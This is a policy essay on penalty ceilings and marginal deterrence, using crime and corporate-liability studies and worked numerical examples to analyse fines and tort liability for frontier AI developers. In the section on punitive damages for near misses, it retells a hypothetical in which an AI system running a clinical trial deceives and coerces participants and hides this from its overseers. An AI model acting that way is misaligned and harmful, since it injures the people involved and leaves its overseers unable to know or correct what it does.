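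Marvell and Moody (2001), in *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws*, compared homicide rates in all fifty states from 1970 to 1998, allowing for differences in age, income, unemployment and prison population. They found that three-strikes laws raised homicides by 10–12% in the short run, or about 1,400 extra deaths a year, and by 23–29% in the long run. Homicides were falling across the country at the time, so the estimate means they fell more slowly in states with these laws.

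Other crimes barely changed. That fits the theory, since the laws gave offenders a new reason to kill witnesses but no similar reason to commit more thefts. But killing a witness brings more police attention. In 1997 the police cleared 66% of murders and only 26% of reported robberies, so the expected punishment for murder could be much higher even when the sentences were equal. Marvell and Moody answer that homicides can rise noticeably even if very few robbers respond to the laws. There were about six homicides for every thousand other violent crimes, so if one in a thousand of those crimes turned into a killing, homicides would rise by about 17%.

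The pattern across states makes me doubt that explanation. California had the most severe law and had sentenced 4,468 people under it by July 1998, but the estimated effect on homicides was an increase of about 3% in one version of the analysis and a decrease of about 3% in another. Georgia had the second most severe law and the second-smallest estimated effect. Nevada also used its law often and had a large increase, but most of the other states probably sentenced hardly anyone under theirs. Marvell and Moody suggest that criminals elsewhere overestimated their danger, and that in California the law prevented enough crimes to offset the extra killings. Both are possible, but homicides may also have fallen faster in the comparison states for unrelated reasons. In New York, which had no such law, they fell by 62% between 1993 and 1998, and leaving that state out reduces the estimated effect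 to 7–8%.

*Unintended Consequences of Politically Popular Sentencing Policy* (Kovandzic, Sloan and Vieraitis, 2002) also found more homicides under three-strikes laws, using data from 188 large cities. The increase was 13–14% in the short run and 16–24% in the long run, according to ScienceBlog's *Criminology & Public Policy Study*. The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because both examined the same laws over much the same years. Anything else that slowed the fall in homicides in those states would have biased both results.

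Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo tested the theory on a wider range of crimes in *Marginal Deterrence at Work* (2017). They combined the sentences of a representative sample of American prisoners with proxies for each state's maximum punishment and monitoring costs over fifty years. Sentences rose with the seriousness of the offence, and varied with maximum penalties and monitoring costs as the theory of an optimal schedule predicts. Offenders also committed crimes that did less harm where sanctions rose more steeply.

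That last result supports marginal deterrence, but states choose their own penalties, and those where penalties rise more steeply with the severity of the crime may differ in policing, poverty or other factors. The sample also leaves out offenders who avoided prison. The fact that sentences rise with severity is weaker evidence, since legislators who care only about what criminals deserve would also punish worse crimes more heavily.

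### Prisoners serving life without parole

If the theory applies in its simplest form, prisoners who will never be released should be especially dangerous, because the courts can't add to their time in prison. *Nothing to Lose?* (Cunningham and Sorensen, 2006) compared 1,897 Florida prisoners serving life without parole with 7,147 serving ten years or more, all of whom entered prison between 1998 and 2002. The two groups had similar rates of violent misconduct when held at the same security level.

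In a later study with the same main title, *Nothing to Lose?*, Sorensen and Reidy (2019) compared two more similar groups, prisoners serving life with and without the possibility of parole. The groups did not differ significantly in how many rules they broke or how soon they first broke one. Misconduct was slightly more common at first among those without parole, but the difference disappeared after about eighteen months.

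These findings count against the idea that a maximum sentence makes people reckless. They don't show that people ignore incentives, because prisoners serving the longest possible term can still be punished further. A prison can take away visits, a job, a better cell or the company of other inmates, and a man who expects to spend forty years there has more reason than most to care about them. Florida also has the death penalty, so a prisoner who killed someone could face a heavier sentence.

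The comparison is also limited because many of the other prisoners had sentences of several decades, so their prospects of release were distant too. Prisons may also watch lifers more closely, and comparing people at the same security level removes only part of that difference. Still, if having no release date strongly affected behaviour, the effect should have appeared in samples of this size.

### Companies and the debts they can escape

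The evidence on companies is better. Most of it concerns the effect of changes in the sanction ceiling, rather than what companies do once they are above it. But a company that takes less care when its ceiling falls is responding to the ceiling.

In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) studied the American law that makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. Cleanups cost $43 million on average, but some cost far more. The government claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, which went bankrupt and paid only a fraction. Before 1998, when a subsidiary could not pay, some federal appeals courts held its parent company liable if the parent had the power to control the subsidiary. Others held the parent liable only if the parent had run the polluting site itself. In 1998, the Supreme Court applied the narrower rule nationwide in *United States v. Bestfoods*.

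The ruling lowered the heaviest possible penalty for plants in some parts of the country but not in others. Akey and Appel compared the two groups of plants across 6,953 parent companies, including plants with the same owner or the same chemicals. Over the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection put 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground. They also cut production-related measures against pollution by 15–17%. They did not produce noticeably more or hire more people, so the extra waste seems to have come from taking less care.

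The increase was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries, as the theory of judgment-proof companies predicts. A solvent subsidiary expects to pay for its own cleanup, so its parent's protection matters less. This is the strongest study of the group, because a court changed the ceiling and the companies could not choose whether the change applied to them. But it measures pounds of routine waste, so it can't show whether a plant already facing ruin would make a disaster ten times worse to save money.

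Judson Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a change in the opposite direction. Texas began to require oil and gas producers to put up a bond, or similar security, that the state could use if they failed to clean up their wells. This made it harder for small producers to escape their debts through bankruptcy. Their environmental records improved substantially and they produced less, while larger companies with better records took over most of the lost production. The main difficulty is explaining why, because a bond makes a producer pay for more of the damage but also brings in a bonding company that can refuse a bad risk, and some of the worst operators may have left. The bonds were also tiny compared with the cost of a major accident.

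A company can also respond to liability by reducing the most it can be made to pay. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, considered jobs that expose workers to substances that make them ill many years later. A large company that does this work itself risks enormous damages. If it hands the work to a small company, that company may have closed or run out of money before anyone falls ill. Using data on new small firms between 1967 and 1980, Ringleb and Wiggins linked the stricter liability of the early 1970s to substantial changes in the entry of small companies into risky sectors. They took this as a sign that businesses were separating hazardous work from their other assets.

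Their data cover the creation of companies, so the motive is an inference. Austin and Alberini (2001), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, give some reason for caution. They compared accidental pollution releases under different state liability laws and found that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but that their number had not necessarily grown. They also found that strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe, once they allowed for the possibility that pollution had led states to adopt it. The result on severity suggests that companies do limit damage when they expect to pay for it.

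Some companies near ruin become more cautious instead of gambling. In *Growing Out of Trouble?* (2010), Gormley and Matsa studied firms that faced large new liabilities because scientists had found that a substance their workers handled caused cancer. These firms tended to buy unrelated businesses with steady cash flows, which made bankruptcy less likely. Shareholders lost money on the purchases, and Gormley and Matsa think managers were mainly protecting themselves. A manager whose job and savings depend on one company may be much more cautious than that company's limited liability implies.

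### Leaders who have already committed atrocities

None of this evidence involves very large-scale harm. The closest evidence I know of concerns political leaders. Until the late 1990s, a ruler responsible for atrocities could often give up power and retire safely abroad. That became riskier after 1998, when British police arrested the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet in London and governments agreed to create the International Criminal Court.

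In *The Justice Dilemma*, Daniel Krcmaric (2020) finds that the change made leaders who were already culpable less willing to go into exile and gave them a reason to keep fighting, so their civil wars lasted longer. But the threat of prosecution also seems to have produced absolute deterrence, by keeping some other leaders from committing atrocities in the first place.

Krcmaric studies a small number of leaders, and much else changed in international politics around 1998. The leaders' choice between holding on to power and giving it up also differs from choosing whether to kill more people. An AI developer would be in the most similar position after it had already done something that would ruin it. Its managers might then hide what had happened, or keep a dangerous system running in the hope of earning enough to recover, because they would lose everything by reporting honestly and could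 lose no more from a worse accident.

### Is the severity of a penalty what matters?

Most criminologists think the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. If so, the gap between a ten-year sentence and a twenty-year one may matter less than the theory suggests, because offenders may pay little attention to either.

The estimated effects of harsher sentences that Roodman discusses are small. Taken at face value, Helland and Tabarrok's result means that quadrupling a sentence cut arrests by 15%, or about 1.2% less crime for each 10% increase in sentence length. A study of longer sentences for gun crimes implied a similar figure. By comparison, he cites an estimate that 10% more policing reduces crime by about 3.5%, though police can prevent crime in ways unrelated to punishment. Finland doubled its maximum sentence for drunk driving from two years to four in 1950, and doubled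 it again for fatal accidents in 1957. Neither change led to an obvious fall in accidents.

Making punishment more certain has worked better, but not consistently. In 1967 Britain made it an offence to drive with more than a set level of alcohol in the blood. Deaths and serious injuries fell noticeably, especially on weekend nights, but most of the gain disappeared within a few years. The sociologist Laurence Ross thought drivers had at first overestimated the chance of getting caught. In 1970 the police gave only one breath test for every two million miles driven.

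HOPE, a probation programme in Hawaii, punished every violation quickly. Within a year, 21% of its participants were arrested, against 47% of people on ordinary probation. When researchers tried the same approach in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas, 40% of participants were arrested, against 44% of people on ordinary probation, and convictions did not fall. A trial in Delaware also had little effect. Steven Alm, the judge behind HOPE, objected that the programme had always included treatment and support as well as punishment.

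Roodman's general conclusion, on the website of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is that the prospect of prison does not deter much at present levels. That weakens the case for worrying about flat penalties and, equally, the case for fixing them. An offender who ignores the difference between two sentences will commit the same crime whether or not the law punishes the worse one more heavily.

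The effects of certainty and severity also depend on each other. Ross observed that the length of a sentence matters less to someone who doesn't expect to be caught. A penalty gradient should therefore have the most effect where detection is likely, but most of these studies concern crimes that are unlikely to be detected.

Research on corporate crime has broadly similar findings. Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) combined the results of many studies in *What Works?* and found that offending fell most clearly when authorities used several measures together. They thought regular inspections could have a substantial effect, particularly alongside cooperation and education, but found the evidence for relying on punishment alone much less convincing. Because such studies mostly concern ordinary violations and penalties that companies can pay, they provide some evidence about how to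 make companies obey the law but very little about how a company would behave if it could not be punished any further.

### Which of these offenders resembles an AI developer?

AI developers have little in common with most of the people in the sentencing studies. A robber may act on impulse and know little about the law, while a developer plans its projects over months or years and has lawyers who can tell it what it would owe. Street criminals' weak response to longer sentences is therefore a poor guide to how a developer would respond. I would give more weight to the pollution studies, which show companies adjusting their safety spending after a fairly technical change in who would pay for a future cleanup.

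The effect that Akey and Appel found was strongest among subsidiaries with little money. It is probably irrelevant to ordinary accidents at some of the richest companies in the world, but a $10 trillion accident would leave any of those companies insolvent.

We don't know whether managers at AI developers would think about a $10 trillion accident at all. Chemical companies have some idea of their risk because they have seen competitors go bankrupt over cleanup costs, but no AI developer has seen a competitor cause a loss that large. If managers treat the chance as zero, the size of the maximum penalty won't affect what they do.

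A rich developer could also try to reduce the most it can lose, as Ringleb and Wiggins think other businesses did. It would struggle to have a small company train its largest models, since a small company could not afford the computers. It could more easily let a thinly funded partner run a risky application of a finished model. Large developers may also be protected by the prospect of a government bailout, which a small oil producer lacks. Trout notes that this prospect can limit a company's losses, and asks whether the AI industry has become too big to fail. If managers expect a rescue, the most they can lose may be well below what their company owns.

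The state has only a few frontier developers to watch, so inspectors could visit each one regularly, which police can't do for every driver. The evidence on certainty suggests that this would make any penalty more effective. A regulator could also use smaller sanctions, as prisons do with people serving life, such as delaying a release or restricting a company's use of computing power. These would still matter to a developer whose fine could go no higher, but the regulator would have to act before an accident, because a company bankrupted by one would not remain under its authority for decades as a prisoner does.

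But small numbers also make averages less reassuring. If Iyengar's figures were right, California's trade-off would be reasonable, with many fewer crimes but a somewhat more violent mix among those that remained. The same trade-off could be worthless with AI. Suppose ten developers are each running plan A, which has an expected harm of $1 billion, and a harsh but flat penalty persuades nine to stop. If the tenth switches to plan B, which has an expected harm of $10 billion, the total expected harm is still $10 billion.

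## How should penalties be spaced beneath a ceiling?

When the heaviest penalty can't go any higher, the only way to make penalties increase with harm is to lower the ones beneath it. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) point out in *Public Enforcement of Law* that strengthening marginal deterrence this way can weaken absolute deterrence, because the penalties for lesser acts may have to fall so far that they no longer keep people from committing those acts.

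Suppose the longest possible sentence is 40 years and conviction is certain. A hundred people could commit a lesser offence, and each would accept up to 35 years in prison to do so. Ten others could commit either the lesser offence, for which they would accept up to 50 years, or a graver one, for which they would accept up to 60. The graver offence always carries 40 years. In the table, each lesser offence causes 1 unit of harm and each graver offence causes H units.

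| Sentence for the lesser offence | What the hundred do | What the ten do | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | Nothing | Graver offence | 10H |
| 32 years | Lesser offence | Graver offence | 100 + 10H |
| 25 years | Lesser offence | Lesser offence | 110 |

When both offences carry a 40-year sentence, the ten choose the graver one because it leaves them 20 years ahead instead of 10. If the sentence for the lesser offence falls to 25 years, that offence leaves them 25 years ahead, so they switch to it. But the lesser offence now also leaves the hundred 10 years ahead, so they start offending. The result is 110 lesser offences instead of ten graver ones, and total harm falls only if a graver offence is more than 11 times as harmful as a lesser one.

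For grading to reduce total harm, the graver offence must be more than 1 + N/M times as harmful as the lesser one, where N is the number of people the lighter sentence tempts into the lesser offence and M is the number it steers there from the graver one. Plan B's expected harm is $10 billion, ten times plan A's. If a hundred companies could run only A and ten could run either, the threshold would be 11, and grading would raise expected harm from $100 billion (ten companies running B) to $110 billion (110 companies running A). With twenty companies in the first group instead of a hundred, the threshold drops to 3 and grading is clearly better.

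A compromise penalty can be worse than either extreme. At 32 years, the hundred offend, but the ten still prefer the graver offence, by 20 years to 18. The compromise therefore adds a hundred offences without leading any of the ten to choose the lesser one.

Grading also uses more prison time, 2,750 years compared with 400 under the flat schedule (ten people for 40 years each). Fines don't have this drawback.

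A higher ceiling would remove the conflict. With a maximum of 50 years, a 37-year sentence for the lesser offence would keep the hundred out of crime, and the ten would still prefer the lesser offence, by 13 years to 10.

### How light should the lightest penalties be?

In *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, Mookherjee and Png (1994) worked out the best penalty schedule for people who choose how much of a harmful activity to do. In their model, the authorities monitor every level of the activity at the same rate but can prosecute and punish the levels differently. Mookherjee and Png found that at the low end of the scale, the expected penalty should rise by less than the harm, and that some very minor acts should be legal even though they do harm.

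An example with two factories shows why this can make sense. Each can dump up to ten gallons of waste, every gallon does $100 of harm, and the maximum expected fine is $500. Dumping saves the first factory $90 a gallon and the second $45. If the expected fine matches the harm until it reaches the maximum, it rises to $500 at the fifth gallon and stays there. The first factory dumps all ten gallons, because it saves $900 and expects to pay $500. The second dumps none, because even dumping all ten would save it only $450.

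Suppose instead that the first five gallons are legal and each further gallon adds $100 to the expected fine. The first factory now stops at five, since every gallon after that costs more than it saves. The second factory, which used to dump nothing, also dumps five. With one factory of each kind, the total is ten gallons under both schedules. With two factories like the first and one like the second, the total falls from twenty gallons to fifteen.

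For the more harmful acts, Mookherjee and Png find that the expected penalty may need to rise by less or more than the extra harm, depending on how the cost of monitoring compares with the cost of prosecution and punishment. One reason to charge more is that offenders also impose enforcement costs on the state. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, an offence does $1,000 of harm, the state catches a quarter of offenders, and collecting each fine costs $500. The best fine is $4,500, which is $500 more than the harm alone would justify.

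Even the rule that worse acts should carry heavier penalties doesn't hold in general. Wilde (1989), in *Criminal Choice, Nonmonetary Sanctions, and Marginal Deterrence*, modelled people choosing among different crimes and could derive the rule only in special cases, leaving readers to judge whether those cases were reasonable. To compare crimes at all, he had to assume that enforcement costs were joint, so that the same spending helped to catch both kinds of offender.

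In the published version of the paper, *Criminal choice, nonmonetary sanctions and marginal deterrence* (1992), Wilde described what he called a conundrum in Becker's approach. If a terrible punishment deters everybody, the state never has to carry it out, so its harshness adds no expense and the state can make detection as rare as it likes. But then nobody commits crimes, so there is no one to steer towards a lesser crime. Marginal deterrence therefore matters only for people whom the maximum penalty fails to deter, like the ten in the prison example.

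Friedman and Sjostrom (1993) also asked, in *Hanged for a Sheep*, whether the law should always punish the more serious crime more severely. Their title comes from the proverb that one might as well hang for a sheep as for a lamb, which assumes the same penalty for both thefts. English courts in the early eighteenth century came close to such a system. Friedman writes in *Making Sense of English Law Enforcement in the Eighteenth Century* that it is only a slight exaggeration to say that they either hanged convicted felons or let them go.

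A lighter punishment for the more harmful crime can be right when the less harmful one is much harder to detect. Suppose the state catches one in ten people who do $1,000 of harm and everyone who does $5,000 of harm. Fines that make the expected penalty equal the harm are $10,000 for the less harmful act and $5,000 for the more harmful one. The more harmful act still has the higher expected penalty, so the schedule produces marginal deterrence even though the fine for that act is smaller.

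### Offenders who can take precautions

Some people who have decided to commit an offence can still choose how carefully to commit it. Lionel (2015), in *Optimal Marginal Deterrence and Incentives for Precaution*, models an offence with a basic harm and an aggravated harm, where the offender can spend money to make the aggravated harm less likely. If the authorities want people who offend anyway to take that precaution, the fine for the basic harm should be less than the offender's entire wealth, even when the basic harm is severe.

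A simple version of the problem shows what sets the gap. Say the precaution costs c and lowers the probability of the aggravated harm by d. The state punishes the offender with probability p, the fine is C (all he has) if the aggravated harm occurs, and the fine is F if only the basic harm occurs. A risk-neutral offender takes the precaution only if

c ≤ p × d × (C − F)

If F equals C, the right side is zero and he spends nothing on the precaution. The gap between the fines must be at least c/(pd), so it must be wider when the precaution is expensive, detection is poor, or the aggravated harm was already unlikely.

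The last of these is a serious limitation for rare catastrophes. Suppose a developer has decided to deploy a system illegally, and $200 million of extra work would cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. If punishment is certain and the ceiling is $500 billion, the gap must be at least $200 billion, so the fine for the illegal deployment alone can be no more than $300 billion. If the same work would instead cut the chance from 0.02% to 0.01%, it would still prevent $1 billion of expected harm for $200 million, but the gap would have to be $2 trillion, four times the ceiling. The developer wouldn't pay for the work even if the illegal deployment carried no fine at all.

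### Catching the worst offenders more often

The usual case for graded penalties assumes that the state catches lesser and graver offenders at the same rate. In *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts*, Shavell shows that if one general level of enforcement determines the chance of being caught for every act, penalties may need to rise more steeply with harm when people choose among several acts than when they consider only one. If the state can instead set enforcement separately for each act, the best penalties for the different acts are equal.

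Shavell (1991), in *Specific Versus General Enforcement of Law*, finds that if each enforcement effort targets only one kind of act, extreme penalties for every act are best under a wide range of assumptions. This is because Becker's argument for rare, heavy fines then applies to each act separately. The state can use the same heavy fine for every act and vary how hard it looks for each kind of offender.

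Suppose every offender has $10,000, the lesser act does $1,000 of harm and the graver one does $8,000.

| | Lesser act | Graver act |
|---|---|---|
| One detection rate for both | $2,000 fine × 50% = $1,000 | $10,000 fine × 50% = $5,000 |
| Separate detection rates | $10,000 fine × 10% = $1,000 | $10,000 fine × 80% = $8,000 |

With separate detection rates, the fine is the same for both acts, but the expected fine is eight times as high for the graver one. The state can also move officers away from the lesser act without weakening deterrence there. It can't do this with a single rate, because cutting detection to 10% would reduce the expected fine for the graver act to $1,000. Polinsky and Shavell say this is why penalties should rise with harm when enforcement is general. The state must patrol often enough to deter the worst acts, and once it does, moderate fines are enough for the minor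 ones.

A law that imposes the same penalty for two offences can still give the worse one a higher expected penalty if it is detected more often, so we need to know the detection rates before criticising the law. For an AI regulator with a limited budget, it may be cheaper to look harder for the most dangerous conduct than to rewrite the penalties.

Changing the chance of detection can't help much in the prison example with the 40-year ceiling, though, because conviction there is already certain. The state could keep 40 years for both offences and catch fewer of the lesser offenders. But the ten would switch only if the chance of conviction for the lesser offence fell below 75%, while the hundred would start offending once it fell below 87.5%. The trade-off is the same as before, because offenders respond to the expected sentence, and a lower chance of conviction reduces that just as a shorter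 sentence would.

The state can do better if it has been failing to convict some of the worst offenders. Suppose the maximum is 50 years and the state convicts 75% of people who commit either offence. The expected sentence is 37.5 years, which deters the hundred, but the ten choose the graver offence. If the state then makes conviction certain for the graver offence alone, its expected sentence rises to 50 years. The ten are now 10 years ahead with the graver offence and 12.5 with the lesser, so they switch to the lesser, and the hundred remain deterred. Targeted detection can raise the expected sentence for the graver offence until punishment is certain, without reducing the expected sentence for the lesser one.

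### When there are too few investigators

An agency may not be able to set its detection rates so freely. Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, start from the fact that agencies hire their investigators in advance and can't find more at short notice. A tax inspector may intend to audit every return that claims more than $100,000 in deductions, but if an unusually large number of people claim that much, he can't audit them all. The agency also saves nothing by investigating minor offences less, because it has already paid for the investigators.

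One model has two potential offenders and an authority that can investigate only one of them. Each person chooses no crime, a moderate crime or a severe one. The authority gets a noisy signal of what each has done and investigates whoever looks worse. If both do the same thing, each has a 50% chance of being investigated. When one person commits a crime, the other is therefore less likely to be investigated for committing one too.

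For example, suppose the maximum penalty is 100, and the severe crime is worth 52 to the offender and the moderate crime 26. If only one of two people commits the severe crime, that person has a 60% chance of being investigated and loses 8 on average, so when neither is offending, neither wants to start. If both commit it, each has a 50% chance of being investigated and gains 2 on average, so neither wants to stop. Bond and Hagerty call this second outcome a crime wave.

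Cutting the penalty for the moderate crime from 100 to 53 stops both people from offending. During the wave, someone who switches to the moderate crime looks better than the other offender, so his chance of investigation falls to, say, 44%. His expected penalty is then about 23, which leaves him an average gain of almost 3. That is more than the 2 he was getting, so he switches and the wave ends. But the two can't settle into moderate crime, because each would then have a 50% chance of losing 53. The expected penalty would be 26.5, slightly more than the crime is worth.

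The lighter penalty has ended the severe crimes without causing any moderate ones, which could not happen in the prison example. This is possible because each offender's risk depends on what the other does. Bond and Hagerty prove that when crime waves occur, some reduction in the moderate penalty always helps.

Lowering the moderate penalty can backfire when people would otherwise behave well. Suppose the severe crime is worth 58 to an offender, the moderate one is worth 29, and nobody is offending. If the moderate penalty falls to 50 and a lone moderate offender has a 56% chance of being investigated, his expected penalty is 28, which is less than his gain, so he commits the crime. Bond and Hagerty find that maximum penalties are often best in these conditions, especially if the authority's signal is poor.

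They also find that hiring more investigators can sometimes increase severe crime. Extra investigators can raise the risk for moderate offenders by more than the risk for severe ones, which makes it harder to deter moderate offenders from committing the severe crime. Better information about whom to investigate doesn't have this effect. It can also partly substitute for spacing the penalties, because people already have a reason to be the lesser offender when the authority usually picks out the worse one. The model is very simple and assumes that both people get the same benefit from crime, but it gives a regulator a reason to pay for information about where the danger is before paying for more inspections.

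### Could AI inspectors target the gravest risks?

Since there are so few frontier developers, a regulator could keep inspectors permanently at each one and audit smaller companies occasionally. It would then be more likely to detect a catastrophic project than a minor violation at a start-up.

Shavell's argument for equal penalties requires a separate detection rate for each act that the same developer might commit, which is harder to achieve. An inspector who reads a company's test records and access logs might find a late report, a skipped safety test and a dangerous system running without proper containment. Like the police officer at the roadside, the inspector catches whatever there is to see. The regulator can still vary its effort to some extent, for example by monitoring the largest training runs continuously and checking only a sample of the paperwork.

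But the regulator may not know which projects are the most serious until it has investigated them. Two training runs of the same size can look identical from outside but produce systems with different abilities, and the developer may not know what a system can do before testing it. A developer running plan B also has a strong reason to make it look like plan A. If most of the danger arises while the company is using the system internally, there may be no product or customer complaint to alert the regulator.

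Investigators could also be scarcest when the regulator most needs them. Few people can judge whether a frontier system is safe, and many of them work for the developers. If several developers cut corners at once to keep up with each other, each violation would draw investigators away from the rest, much as in Bond and Hagerty's crime wave. Developers follow their rivals closely, so they would notice that investigators were stretched thin.

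It seems best for the regulator to rely on detection to distinguish dangerous companies from the rest, and on graded penalties to distinguish between the acts of a single company. Graded penalties would matter less if inspectors got much better at recognising the worst projects early.

### Pricing the harm or removing the gain

Spacing penalties beneath a ceiling is difficult when offenders' gains are near or above it. In the prison example, the gains were worth 35, 50 and 60 years, and the maximum sentence was 40 years. If the gains had been worth a tenth as much, a flat sentence of either seven or 40 years would have deterred all 110 people.

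If the penalty equals the harm, an offender still has reason to commit the act when he gains more from it than others lose. A penalty that removes the gain is meant to stop the act altogether, so its size depends on that gain. Friedman (1981) treats both principles as special cases of one rule, under which the punishment equals the net cost to society of changing punishments so that one more crime occurs. That cost includes the damage from the crime and any change in enforcement costs, so it can be higher or lower than the damage alone.

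The fine needed to make someone take a precaution can be much lower than the fine that reflects the harm. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a person who should take a $700 precaution to prevent $1,000 of harm. If the chance of detection is 25%, a $4,000 fine makes the expected fine equal to the harm. But any fine above $2,800 is enough to make him take the precaution, because the expected fine then exceeds $700. Fines above $4,000 also work, since he can avoid them by complying. The regulator therefore doesn't need an exact figure, although very high fines may lead people to spend too much on precautions if courts make mistakes.

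Lawmakers would probably rather forbid a gamble with civilization than put a price on it. Suppose they forbid plan B and allow plan A, and B would earn the developer $5 billion more. If the regulator has a 10% chance of discovering that the developer is running B, and can fine it for that alone, any fine above $50 billion makes A the better choice for the developer. That $50 billion is one-tenth of the $500 billion ceiling and only 0.5% of the $10 trillion that B could destroy. With the fine at the ceiling, a detection rate slightly above 1% would be enough.

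A schedule based on gains also leaves room for many steps. If each more dangerous project earns an extra $5 billion and the chance of detection is 50%, the fines need to be a little over $10 billion apart, so almost fifty steps fit beneath a $500 billion ceiling. A schedule based on harm reaches that ceiling at a loss of $250 billion, and the fine stops rising for larger losses. Stigler's condition, which ties penalties to the offender's gains, is therefore much more useful under a ceiling than a rule that ties them to harm.

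This solution fails if the penalty cannot be imposed until an accident happens. Plan B's expected penalty is then only $0.5 billion, and the fine would have to be $5 trillion to cancel the $5 billion gain.

It also fails if the gain is too large. If a developer believes that plan B would win it a market worth $1 trillion, no fine within the $500 billion ceiling could deter it, even if detection were certain. The executives may also have more to gain than the law can take from them, particularly if they hold billions of dollars in the company's shares. Coffee described this trap for companies, and *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* (Shavell 1985) discusses it as part of the case for punishments other than fines, such as prison.

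Adding prison creates its own spacing problem. Because prison costs society more than fines do, Polinsky and Shavell recommend raising the fine to its maximum before using prison. Every offence serious enough for prison would then carry the same fine, and the penalties would differ only in the length of the sentence. If the fine had already bankrupted an executive, all of those differences would have to fit within his remaining lifespan.

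Estimating a company's gains accurately matters less if plan A is legal, because regulators can set the fine for plan B far above any plausible gain. If A is also an offence, setting its fine well above the likely gain leaves less room to punish B more heavily. Suppose detection is certain, fines are capped at $500 billion, and the regulator, unsure how much A is worth to the developer, sets A's fine at $498 billion. The fine for B can then be at most $2 billion higher, so a developer that is willing to break the law anyway will choose B, which earns it $5 billion more than A.

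## Can civil liability charge for a catastrophe before it happens?

Civil courts award damages after someone has suffered harm, which is too late for a catastrophe because the developer will be bankrupt and the court may no longer exist. Lawyers and economists have proposed several ways to collect the money earlier, while the developer can still pay. Strict liability, the more familiar reform, makes a developer pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful, but the damages would still come too late.

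### Strict liability leaves the ceiling in place

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The bill defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute's summary of the bill, argues that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's labs.

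The bill would help victims win, but a developer could still lose no more than it owns. Suppose that victims could prove negligence 40% of the time and that the developer can pay at most $500 billion. The expected penalty is then $0.4 billion for plan A, which has a 10% chance of causing $10 billion in harm, and $0.2 billion for plan B, which has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. Strict liability raises these penalties to $1 billion and $0.5 billion. Both plans become less attractive, but the developer now saves $0.5 billion in expected penalties by choosing B, up from $0.2 billion.

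The bill slightly increases the money available to victims. If several developers contributed to a model, victims can collect the full sum from any of them. A parent company is also liable if it manages the development day to day. Parents that leave management to a subsidiary are not liable, much as under the *Bestfoods* ruling on toxic sites, and neither are passive investors. Unlimited shareholder liability would make more money available by letting victims collect from investors' own wealth.

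In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability, partly because it gives developers better incentives when a disaster could bankrupt them. He imagines a developer with $5 billion that risks causing a $200 billion disaster and can choose one of three safety programmes. The basic programme costs $10 million and cuts the risk from 2% to 1%. The advanced programme costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and the comprehensive programme costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%.

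Under strict liability the developer picks the basic programme, which costs it $60 million including the expected loss of its assets. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence would give it a strong incentive to adopt either the advanced or the comprehensive programme, but his numbers support this only for the advanced one. If courts demanded the advanced programme, the developer would pay $50 million to avoid a cost of $60 million. If they demanded the comprehensive one, it would rather be negligent than spend $200 million, although moving from advanced to comprehensive prevents $800 million of expected harm for an extra $150 million.

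### Damages for what nearly happened

Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) proposes that courts charge developers for the risk of an uninsurable catastrophe after a near miss. In a near miss, a system does harm that its developer can afford to pay for, but in a way that suggests it could easily have caused such a catastrophe. The developer would pay for the victim's actual loss, plus punitive damages for the risk of the catastrophe.

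In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Split among the participants, that gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

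Weil gives the general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. A plaintiff's punitive award is

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. CP is the plaintiff's own loss, and CT is all the compensable harm that the developer's conduct could have been expected to cause. In the last fraction, EP is an elasticity that measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve that risk, and 0.2 if they cut the risk by only 10%. EA is the average elasticity for all the compensable harms.

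Suppose the system in the trial also made billing errors that cost other people another $10 million. Preventing its deception would have reduced the risk of catastrophe much more (an elasticity of 1) than preventing the billing errors (an elasticity of 0.2). For the same loss, a deceived participant would therefore receive five times as much in punitive damages as someone billed incorrectly. Total punitive damages would still be $2 billion, because the elasticities only affect how it is divided among the plaintiffs.

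Whether $2 billion is enough depends on how likely the near miss was. If the trial was certain to go wrong, the developer pays exactly the expected harm. If the chance was only 10%, the developer expects to pay a tenth of the expected harm. The formula corrects for this when CT is the harm expected in advance, which would be $1 million rather than $10 million. The punitive award then rises to $20 billion. But Weil also describes calculating CT by adding up the harm the system has actually done, which would leave the award at $2 billion and undercharge the developer.

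Plan B's expected uninsurable harm is $10 billion, so under the corrected rule the award must be $10 billion divided by the chance of a near miss.

| Chance of a near miss | Award needed | Award the developer can pay | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 billion | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| 2% | $500 billion | $500 billion | $10 billion |
| 1% | $1 trillion | $500 billion | $5 billion |
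| 0.1% | $10 trillion | $500 billion | $0.5 billion |

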